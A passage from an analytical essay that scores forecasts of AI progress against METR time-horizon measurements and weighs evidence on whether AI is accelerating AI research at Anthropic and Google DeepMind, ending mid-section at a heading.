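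METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty but still considers the larger set an improvement. So the drop from 165 to 131 days is mostly a change in the measurement and doesn't show that progress sped up. The speed-up since 2023 appears on both sets of tasks. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, which varied the times people took on the tasks. Changing the tasks themselves moved doubling times by about twice as much.

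People quote several of these numbers as METR's trend. *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. That is between METR's figures for models since 2023 and since 2024. Newsroom America attributes a four-month doubling time to METR's original chart, but the original figure was seven months. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly but getting harder to measure.

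### One year of extrapolation

In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon METR had measured, about one hour. A simple test of the trend is to extend that horizon at the two rates METR had discussed. The table compares the results with METR's later estimates, all on the newer tasks.

| Model | Months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Forecast, 7-month doubling | Forecast, 4-month doubling | METR's estimate |
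|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.4 | 1.7 hours | 2.5 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.0 | 2.4 hours | 4.7 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.4 | 3.1 hours | 7.2 hours | About 12 hours |

Both forecasts were too low for all three models. The seven-month forecast fell below METR's uncertainty interval each time, while the four-month forecast stayed within it. After almost a year, the seven-month forecast was too low by a factor of 3.9 and the four-month forecast by a factor of 1.7. The seven-month forecast puts a 12-hour horizon in March 2027, more than a year late, and the four-month forecast puts it in May 2026, three months late.

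Neither error is surprising, since Farmer and Lafond's formula, extrapolated to something that grows as fast as time horizons, gives a typical one-year error of a factor of 2.7. But the four-month forecast was a harder choice in March 2025 than it looks in hindsight. It was a guess based on six models, and METR's range of three to five months for the doubling time would have put the horizon in early February 2026 between 5 and 14 hours.

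### Schrittwieser's three predictions

In a September 2025 essay, Schrittwieser predicted that models would work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. At a 50% success rate, this came true almost five months early, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 has a lower bound of 5.3 hours, which leaves some doubt, but the results on individual tasks remove most of that doubt. METR had 19 software tasks that it thought would take people more than eight hours, and according to Cotra, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

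It solved only four of the 19 reliably, so the prediction had not come true at 80% success by February. In METR's earlier results, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If that ratio still held, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was two to three hours, and 80% horizons would have had to double every 73 to 103 days to reach eight hours by the end of June. METR's fastest trend, a doubling every 89 days, is in the middle of that range.

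Other evidence doesn't settle whether the prediction came true. Naam's reconstruction, which converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons, puts the best models at 26.7 hours at 80% success on 1 September 2026. This suggests that they had passed eight hours by midsummer, but nobody measured it on METR's tasks. Naam's comparison also implies an 80% horizon of only about 12 minutes for OpenAI's internal work. If "a full day" means a day of real work at that reliability, the prediction was a clear miss.

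Schrittwieser also predicted that at least one model would match human experts across many industries before the end of 2026. GPT-5.2 did this on GDPval, the evaluation Schrittwieser relied on, whose tasks come from nine industries. By that evaluation, the prediction came true with most of the year left, since METR had already added GPT-5.2 to its chart in early February. However, models have since fallen short on judgement in METR's more open-ended tasks. The third prediction is that models will frequently outperform experts on many tasks by the end of 2027.

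### Forecasts that ran too fast

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, thought time horizons could plausibly reach eight hours by that August. Companies were scaling up reinforcement learning enormously, and Greenblatt thought that this and much larger training runs might produce a jump. After GPT-5 came out, Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far* (2025) that the jump had not happened. Eight hours was a fast scenario, not Greenblatt's central forecast, but Greenblatt had also expected somewhat more progress in software engineering by that point in 2025.

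When a quantity grows this quickly, a forecast can miss its level by a wide margin and still be nearly right about when it gets there. This scenario required a time horizon of about eight hours, 3.5 times GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours six months after GPT-5.

Greenblatt then lowered the forecast to one doubling every 170 days for the next two years, which would bring two-week tasks within reach around the start of 2028. This soon proved too slow, as it implied a horizon of 4.8 hours in early February 2026, when Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. Starting instead from GPT-5's 3.6-hour horizon on METR's newer tasks raises the forecast to 7.5 hours and reduces the error from a factor of 2.5 to 1.6. Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that models would do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, since that would require a doubling every 96 days. Five months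 later, METR's revised estimate of the doubling time for models since 2024 was 89 days.

*AI 2027*, a scenario of AI progress from 2025 through 2027 that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, was much more specific. One of its graphs has a superexponential line on which the 80% horizon reaches four hours at the end of 2025. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, reported that August that METR's 80% figure for GPT-5 was 25 minutes, up from 20 for the previous best models. Someone replied that this was strong evidence against the superexponential line, since catching up would take another large jump by the end of the year.

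The commenter was right, because an 80% horizon of four hours normally goes with a 50% horizon of 16 to 24 hours, and the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2025 was about five hours. *AI 2027* was also too optimistic about coding scores. According to another commenter, it predicted that models would score 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, by the end of August 2025. The best score was about 64% when the scenario came out and 75% that August, so models made about half the predicted gain.

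Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimate in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on its quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they judge most of its qualitative predictions to be on schedule. At that pace, a year of real time brought the progress predicted for just under eight months. Counting every prediction equally instead of averaging by category gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though Lifland and Kokotajlo consider this a worse indicator. In July 2026 they added that newer data pointed to about 75%.

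So the scenario was too fast, but by much less than its graph of time horizons suggests. Near the steep end of a superexponential curve, a delay of a few months produces a very large error in the predicted time horizon.

### Forecasts that ran too slow

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, the same forecasters (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened their timelines again. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would value more than all of its human software engineers moved from late 2029, his estimate at the end of 2025, to mid-2028. They had put the current doubling time at 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo now chose 4 months and Lifland 4.5. They gave three reasons: METR's revised tasks showed a faster trend, new models such as Opus 4.6 had stayed on that trend, and they had further analysed the doubling time implied by the existing data.

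By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues had concluded that, if METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is correct, AI was speeding up AI research by as much as *AI 2027* had expected for five months later. This doesn't conflict with the 75% grade, because a scenario can overestimate progress on benchmarks while underestimating how much AI contributes to research.

In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below 15 and a 20% chance that it would be above 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra went higher in case the recent, faster pace was the better guide. Seven weeks later, after METR's result for Opus 4.6, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the year-end figure would be over 100 hours. Ten months of the year remained, so the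 judgment that the first forecast was too low rests partly on the second. The year-end figure may never be known precisely, because METR called estimates above 16 hours unreliable on the tasks it was using.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts from a wider range of people with 18 months of AI progress. He found that most of them had expected slower progress than occurred. The general public underestimated it most, along with superforecasters, who have excellent records in predicting geopolitical events. AI experts did better. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and someone who assumed that the advances they predicted within six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

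Todd's own forecast is the most useful for judging trends. In March 2025, Todd argued that the main drivers of progress would keep working through 2028, and worked out what a continuation of the trend would mean by the end of 2026. Those drivers have kept working so far, but the numbers turned out too low. Being right that a trend will continue isn't enough if the rate is wrong. (The forecast that horizons were about to level off at a few hours did worse still, since Opus 4.6 exceeded that ceiling within two weeks of the paper's date.)

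### Did progress speed up?

If everyone who used the long-run average was too low, the growth rate may have changed. Epoch AI tested this in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, published in April 2026. It used four measures of ability:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, with data from March 2022;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, from the January 2026 version;
- an index that combines several mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath;
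- an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch AI built the mathematics index with a logistic formula like the one behind its main index, but applied it to individual questions instead of whole benchmarks. The WeirdML index works similarly, but also allows for lucky guesses and for questions on which scores cannot reach 100%.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas below, y is ability, t is time in years, and the other letters are constants chosen to fit the data. For METR's measure, y is the logarithm of the horizon, so a straight line means the horizon grows exponentially.

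| Curve | Formula | Meaning for a time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Doubling time stays constant |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Reasoning models have their own level and doubling time |
| Piecewise line | A line with at most one break | Doubling time changes at most once |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c·ln t) | Growth rate rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Growth rate rises by a fixed amount each year |
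| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Growth rate keeps rising |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | Growth rate itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Horizon becomes infinite at time t₀ |

Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later models, not by how closely they fitted past data. It fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff date, initially January 2024 for METR's horizons and June 2024 for its own index, and measured the error on later models. Then it added the next model to the data and repeated the test. It recorded errors on the next model alone and on all models within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. Before comparing the curves, it chose the six-month window as the main test because a longer one would have left too little data.

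The choice of models could also have affected the result. If companies start to release small updates more often, a chart of record-breaking models gets more points and can seem to show faster progress. Epoch AI therefore prepared the data in four ways, including one that tracks the best ability available each day and one that uses only major releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The main conclusions held in all four.

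On three of the measures, progress had sped up since 2023, and separating reasoning models from other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in ability and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Greenblatt suspected in August 2025 that a single jump, at the release of o3, might explain all of that year's extra progress. Epoch AI's result favors both a jump and a steeper slope. The steeper slope matters much more for a forecast because its effect grows each year, while a jump raises every later year by the same multiple.

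Several of the other accelerating curves predicted almost as well. To test the ranking, Epoch AI dropped one model at a time, or a tenth of the days, and another curve ranked first often enough that it declined to give a precise growth rate. Epoch AI also warns that "reasoning" is a loose label. Over the same few months, companies started using more reinforcement learning and giving models more computing power to answer each question, and Epoch AI can't separate the effects of these changes with its data.

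WeirdML was the only benchmark where a single straight line predicted best. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. The speed-up may be limited to the kinds of work that companies have trained models to do. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year of models released before reasoning models, so a change in slope would be easy to miss.

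The study has two limits as a guide to forecasting. First, six of the eight curves can't bend downward, so they could only test steady growth against faster growth. Only the reasoning split and the piecewise line could have shown a slowdown. Second, Epoch AI tested the curves on data it had not used to fit them, but it chose the curves in 2026, when reasoning models were already known to be a success. A forecaster in January 2024 couldn't have drawn a separate line for reasoning models, because OpenAI released the first one that September.

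The Epoch Capabilities Index has continued to rise quickly since then. Epoch AI's newsletter for 11 November 2026 reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it about a week later. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Growth at that rate from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 would have brought the best score to about 168 in November 2026, roughly three-quarters of the actual gain. This comparison makes the forecast look slightly more accurate than it was, because Epoch AI calculated the 14-point rate in September 2026, after most of the gain.

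If five points still correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, as they did when Epoch AI launched the index, six points above trend would be a little over one doubling. Two models released a week apart are too little evidence to tell whether the slope has changed again or this is another one-off jump.

### Why the record covers only about a year

For forecasts of up to a year, extending the recent growth rate has worked better than using the long-run average. The four-month forecast from March 2025 stayed within a factor of two of METR's estimates, and forecasters who moved towards the long-run average after GPT-5 soon regretted it. This isn't a general rule, because solar installations grew far more slowly in the two years after 2023 than their latest growth rate suggested.

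There are also fewer independent tests than forecasts. The seven-month line, Greenblatt's 170-day forecast and Cotra's 24 hours all look too low because Opus 4.6 did very well on a small number of long tasks. If METR's estimate for that model is too high, all three forecasts are more accurate than they look.

The earliest forecasts from METR's trend date from March 2025, so two-year forecasts can't be scored until March 2027, and five-year forecasts can't be scored until 2030. Testing the method on older data doesn't help much, because METR has estimates for only three models released before 2023. A forecaster in 2021 would have had two points, GPT-2 and GPT-3, and a straight line fits any two points perfectly.

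One year of continued growth on a trend is also weak evidence that the trend will continue for several more. Suppose one person thinks the trend has a 5% chance of breaking each year and another thinks it has a 20% chance. If both views start out equally likely to be right, a year without a break raises the probability of the first to only 54%, because the trend had an 80% chance of continuing even under the second. Five years without a break would raise it to 70%.

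Exponential and faster-than-exponential trends can be hard to tell apart for a year and then separate. One time horizon might double every four months, while another takes four months to double the first time and 10% less time for each doubling than for the one before. After six months, the main period in Epoch AI's test, the second is only about 3% longer. It is 31% longer after one year and 6.5 times as long after two, and its formula reaches infinity after 40 months. With estimates that may be off by a factor of two, a forecaster couldn't distinguish the two during the first year, when most of the checking has taken place.

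Scoring longer forecasts also requires a measurement that stays comparable as models improve. METR's January 2026 revision changed GPT-5's horizon by more than half within six months of the model's release, and by May the revised tasks were too easy to measure the best models' horizons. Anyone predicting a horizon for 2030 should therefore specify the set of tasks, and METR or someone else will have to maintain a version of that set until then.

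## Whether progress is driven by growing inputs or by its own results

One year of successful forecasts can't show whether a trend will last for five, so forecasting that far ahead requires asking what causes the growth. It could come from outside inputs, such as money and computing power, or from AI itself, if better models help researchers build still better ones. The difference matters mainly once the inputs stop growing.

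### Two models that draw the same line

In input-driven growth, ability rises at a speed that depends on what companies put in:

dA/dt = s·I(t)

Here A is ability, measured by a quantity that can double, such as a time horizon. I is the amount of input per year, and s is the ability added by each unit of input. If input grows exponentially, ability soon grows at the same percentage rate.

In feedback growth, the speed depends on how much ability there already is:

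dA/dt = r·A

This is also exponential, at a constant rate r, but it doesn't need growing inputs. It compounds in the sense that its output drives further growth.

Suppose two quantities start at 1 and double every year for three years, one through growing inputs and the other through feedback. After that, companies supply the same amount of inputs each year instead of increasing it.

| Year | Input-driven | Feedback |
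|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 (inputs stop growing) | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 13.5 | 16 |
| 5 | 19.1 | 32 |
| 6 | 24.6 | 64 |
| 10 | 46.8 | 1,024 |

The input-driven quantity now gains about 5.5 a year, and this rate never rises. Two years after the inputs level off, it is behind the results-driven quantity by a factor of only 1.7. If measurements can be off by a factor of two, nobody could be sure which model was right until the third year. A two-year forecast can therefore be within measurement error even if it is wrong about the cause of the growth, but a seven-year forecast would be off by a factor of 22.

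Some inputs don't produce even linear progress when held constant. Researchers who work at a constant pace keep adding to what they know, because discoveries stay useful. But a company that trains its next model with the same methods, data and computing power gets roughly the same model again.

### How long the inputs can keep growing

Computing power is the easiest input to quantify. Kwa (2026), who co-wrote METR's original time-horizon paper, estimates that it triples every year. That is a doubling time of about seven and a half months, close to METR's long-run figure for time horizons. We would expect this match if inputs drove the trend, though it could be a coincidence.

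Computing power can't keep tripling every year for long. If chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar each year, spending has to double every year to make up the rest. An industry that starts at $100 billion a year would reach $1 trillion in a little over three years. After ten years it would be spending about $100 trillion a year, close to the annual output of the world economy. This is why many forecasters expect a slowdown around 2030. If spending then stayed level, computing power would grow only as fast as chips improve, and a time horizon that grew in proportion to it would double about every 20 months.

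For now, the spending partly pays for itself. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a flywheel in which AI companies use growing revenue to buy more computing power. The leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised rate of eightfold when Todd wrote in 2026. This is also feedback, but it depends on customers, who may not keep buying more. OpenAI's annualised revenue was roughly unchanged over the two months to the end of November 2026, according to a December report in Fortune.

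Data is much scarcer in some fields than in others. Developers have already collected much of the useful text on the internet. In mathematics and programming, they can instead give models endless exercises that a computer marks, which requires more computing power but no more collected text. In medical research or robotics, someone usually has to run an experiment or operate a robot to produce new data.

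Better algorithms let a company get more out of its computing power. This input depends on how much research gets done, and AI can now do some of that research. Anthropic regularly asks its newest model to make a piece of training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 made it run about three times as fast in May 2025, and the then unreleased Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The speedup on a real training run is probably much smaller, because engineers have already spent years tuning the code it uses.

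AI companies could once add research labour only by hiring, but now they can also add it by running their own models. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart of the median OpenAI researcher's spending on coding agents, which are models that write and run code by themselves. Spending was near zero in February 2026, about $50 a day in April and roughly $600 a day by late August. Over 250 working days, $600 a day is $150,000 a year, about the cost of another employee. Another twelvefold rise like the one from April to August would bring it to $1.8 million a year per researcher, so spending can't grow at this pace for long unless the agents become far more valuable or far cheaper to run.

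### A one-off expansion of reinforcement learning

Some of the acceleration since reasoning models appeared may come from growth in reinforcement learning, an input that could grow very quickly only once because it started from a tiny share of training compute.

Suppose reinforcement learning uses 1% of a company's training computing power, and the company increases that amount tenfold a year while the total triples. Its share rises to 3% after one year, 11% after two and 37% after three, and would pass 100% before the end of the fourth. From then on, computing power for reinforcement learning can grow no faster than the total, so the extra growth it was providing ends. If the share starts at 5%, it reaches 100% in two and a half years.

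After two years of doubling every three and a half months, horizons would be about 11 times as long as if they had doubled every seven months. If growth then returned to the seven-month pace, that ratio would stay the same.

I find no flaw in the arithmetic, but the date is hard to estimate because companies seldom publish how they divide their computing power. The argument also leaves out any new source of growth that arrives as reinforcement learning slows, and the most important candidate is AI's own contribution to research.

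### When feedback sustains itself

Suppose AI does the research, so that research effort E grows in proportion to ability. More effort brings faster progress. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each further one takes more work. A standard way to combine the two is

growth rate of A = c · E^λ · A^(−β)

The constant c sets the overall speed. The return to effort is λ: doubling the effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. It is below 1 if, for example, researchers duplicate one another's work. How much harder ideas become to find is β: each doubling of ability divides the growth rate by 2^β if effort stays the same. With E proportional to A, the formula becomes

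growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

So growth speeds up if λ is above β, holds steady if they are equal, and slows down if λ is below β. Here is an example of each case, with the first doubling taking a year in all three.

| λ | β | Months taken by the first four doublings | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | Speeds up |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Holds |
| 1 | 1.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 | Fades |

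In the first example, the formula reaches infinity after 41 months, so some limit must slow growth before then. In the third, ability never stops growing, but the fifth doubling takes four years.

These examples assume AI supplies everything research needs. But experiments also need computing power, which a more capable model doesn't supply. Kwa uses a rough estimate from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI multiplies only labour and computing power stays fixed, λ in the first example falls from 1 to 0.55. That is still just above β, but each doubling takes only 3% less time than the one before, instead of 29% less.

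Feedback can also speed up progress a lot without being able to sustain it alone. Suppose λ is below β, but the outside inputs, computing power and staff numbers, keep growing exponentially. Growth then settles at a constant rate, β/(β − λ) times what the outside inputs would produce alone. If β is twice λ, AI doubles the pace of progress for as long as the outside inputs keep growing, and growth fades once they stop growing. A doubled pace is therefore weak evidence that AI progress has become self-sustaining.

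*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by two METR researchers and seven other economists according to METR (2026), states the condition in measurable units. Acceleration sustains itself if one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research effort by more than 15%. For example, Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive. The calibration is very rough, but a calculation from the last two years of progress suggests the true figure is lower.

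The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so at 15 per cent per point, AI would have to multiply research effort sevenfold every year. Even a tenfold increase in effort would be enough only if 16 or fewer points of progress produced it, and the best score rose by 24 points between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR investigated whether AI progress at Anthropic was speeding up further progress. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff interviewed around 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and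 October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If a time horizon tracked the index, its doubling time would fall by almost half.

The interval makes the result look more certain than it is. It covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these alternatives fitted about equally well. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic had also progressed rather slowly before late 2025, which makes the later rise look steeper.

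Newer, unreleased models continue the steeper line, which suggests a lasting change in slope rather than a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could be read as a single jump at Claude Mythos. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors.) The size of the speed-up surprised people who follow the subject closely, including Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year.

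METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If progress is now twice as fast and the effects of the different causes add together, progress would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up was due to AI, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

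Ruling out faster growth in total computing power doesn't fully refute the argument about reinforcement learning, because a company can give reinforcement learning a larger share of a total that grows as steadily as before. METR was able to check this because it saw figures for each kind of training, but readers can't. METR writes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which an outsider would need to estimate λ and β.

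Anthropic's statements were slightly more cautious in public than in private. According to Brinsa, its public report in August described the speed-up from AI as considerable but less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

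I think the published evidence shows that progress at Anthropic has probably sped up, though possibly only a little. The claim that AI is the main cause depends much more on trusting METR's judgment.

### How much faster would researchers have to work?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

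A model's ability depends on algorithms and on the computing power used to train it, and faster research improves only the algorithms. Suppose each had been contributing one unit of progress a year. For total progress to double to four units a year while computing power still contributes one, algorithms have to contribute three. Cotra allows for uncertainty and assumes that algorithms are improving two to three times as fast as before.

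Finding better algorithms takes researchers' time and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, the speed of research goes up with the square root of labour, so researchers have to work four to nine times as fast to make research two to three times as fast. After several months of faster progress, they have also used up more of the easy ideas. Cotra therefore estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that they would have to work about ten times as fast.

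In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff gave a similar number, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR, with good reason, treated this as very loose evidence. In its early 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually made them about 20% slower.

Kwa started from the amount of code instead. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic formula gives

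researcher speed-up = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The answer barely changes if coding and other work are harder or easier to substitute for each other. But more lines of code may not mean more useful code, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa puts the gain at about 2.5 times. If computing power stays the same, Greenblatt's formula then implies that research is 2.5^0.55, or about 1.7, times as fast.

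The two estimates are hard to reconcile. Models improved between the spring, the period Kwa's estimate covers, and October, the date of Cotra's, but going from 2.5 to ten in about half a year would be remarkable. Kwa left out work other than coding, and AI may be helping a great deal with that. AI may also account for less of the acceleration than METR guessed, or the acceleration itself may be nearer the bottom of METR's range.

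Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period. But METR measured a single change of slope, which can't show whether the slope will keep rising, as self-sustaining acceleration requires.

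### A trial on one research task

A randomised trial doesn't rely on people's own sense of how fast they work. But METR found that trials that let some people use AI and forbid it to others no longer work well. In a trial that began in August 2025, more and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). Those who refused were probably the ones AI helped most, so the trial would have underestimated its effect. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

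METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants worked with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster (fine-tuning is extra training that adapts an existing model). Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

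This is better evidence than a poll because people were assigned models at random and the result was a measured running time. The experiment compares two models, so the total speed-up over working without AI could be considerably larger than 1.8-fold. But making a script run faster is an unusually favourable task for AI, because a computer can check every attempt within minutes and nobody has to decide which question is worth studying. A 1.8-fold gain on this task could mean a much smaller gain in research as a whole.

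In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Humans supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

Even if Claude had done its 26% instantly, that alone would have made research only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To double the speed of research, AI must also have helped a lot with the 74% that humans led. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. But a share can't exceed 100%, and the last part of a job is often the hardest to automate. Based on evidence from September, METR (2026) thought Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

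### Google DeepMind's steady line

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment, which are outside inputs.

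In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is a much weaker form of self-improvement than AI doing research without humans.

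The October report is better evidence on the pace of progress because it refers to a measured trend. The pace may have changed in the weeks between, but frequent releases don't show that it did, since a company can release models more often without improving them faster.

The two statements are also compatible. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a company needs more research effort every year to keep its index rising at the same rate. DeepMind's models may now supply some of that extra effort. If so, its progress would have slowed without them.

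## What the scale measures and whether gains carry over to real work

Whether growth is exponential depends on the scale. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both track their progress on an index, where steady improvement appears as a straight line, while METR tracks time horizons, where the same improvement appears as exponential growth.

### Three curves from the same models

If β is 1 in METR's formula, doubling a model's horizon doubles its odds of completing any given task. The table below starts near GPT-5, with a score of 150 on Epoch AI's index and a horizon of about two hours. It adds five index points per doubling of the horizon, the rate when Epoch AI launched the index.

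| Time horizon | Epoch Capabilities Index | Odds of completing an eight-hour task | Success rate on that task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 150 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 4 hours | 155 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 160 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 165 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 32 hours | 170 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 64 hours | 175 | 8 to 1 | 89% |

The horizon grows exponentially, the index grows linearly, and the success rate follows an S-curve. Someone could therefore argue that AI progress is accelerating, steady or levelling off by choosing which measure to report.

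The conversion between the first two columns has remained fairly accurate. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169 on the index, which corresponds to about 28 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that the model can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

### Equal steps and a true zero

To say that AI has become twice as capable, you need a scale with equal steps and a true zero. The Celsius scale has equal steps, but its zero is only the freezing point of water, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. Critics argue that no current scale has either property as a measure of AI ability.

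The Epoch Capabilities Index has an arbitrary zero and unit. GPT-5 scores about 150 on it, but scored 2.7 on Epoch AI's first version. The relative sizes of the gaps between models depend on an assumption that scores on every benchmark follow a logistic curve, which may be shifted or stretched but always has the same basic shape. Other shapes can fit the scores about as well, and they would make some gaps larger and others smaller while keeping the models in nearly the same order.

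Time horizons have a true zero and equal steps as a measure of task length, but not as a measure of ability. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. If ability were proportional to the horizon, that one update would have added more ability than all previous AI progress.

A more believable explanation is that the time people need rises exponentially with difficulty. A maths student might answer one question in a minute and need weeks for another, but few people would call the second question 10,000 times as hard. If time does rise this way, steady gains in ability produce exponential growth in horizons. On METR's tasks, the share solved rises by about six percentage points with each doubling of the horizon. A model that solves 80% of them therefore has a horizon about 32 times as long as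 one that solves 50%.

This is a good argument against saying that AI is becoming exponentially more intelligent. It also weakens models of feedback growth, since "research effort grows in proportion to ability" means little unless ability is measured on a scale where ratios are meaningful. It weakens forecasts about tasks much less, because a prediction that models will complete half of all 40-hour programming tasks by a certain date can be right or wrong regardless of what ability turns out to be.

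### Could the speed-up come from the tests?

Uneven steps could also make steady improvement look like a speed-up when models move from short tasks to long ones. METR's shortest tasks are single actions that take seconds, while its longer ones need many actions in a row. If a model's success rate on each action rises from 98% to 99%, its results on one-action tasks barely change, but its chance of finishing a task that needs 50 successful actions rises from 36% to 61%.

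Something similar may have happened to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Benchmarks released since 2024 separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do, and many of them test the kind of reasoning that newer models had been trained for. WeirdML, the one measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, separates models less sharply. This pattern is suggestive, but it would look much the same if reasoning models really had improved faster on reasoning. Still, the index and the time horizons may share a flaw, so finding a speed-up in both is weaker evidence than it seems.

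### A tenfold jump that was easier than the next

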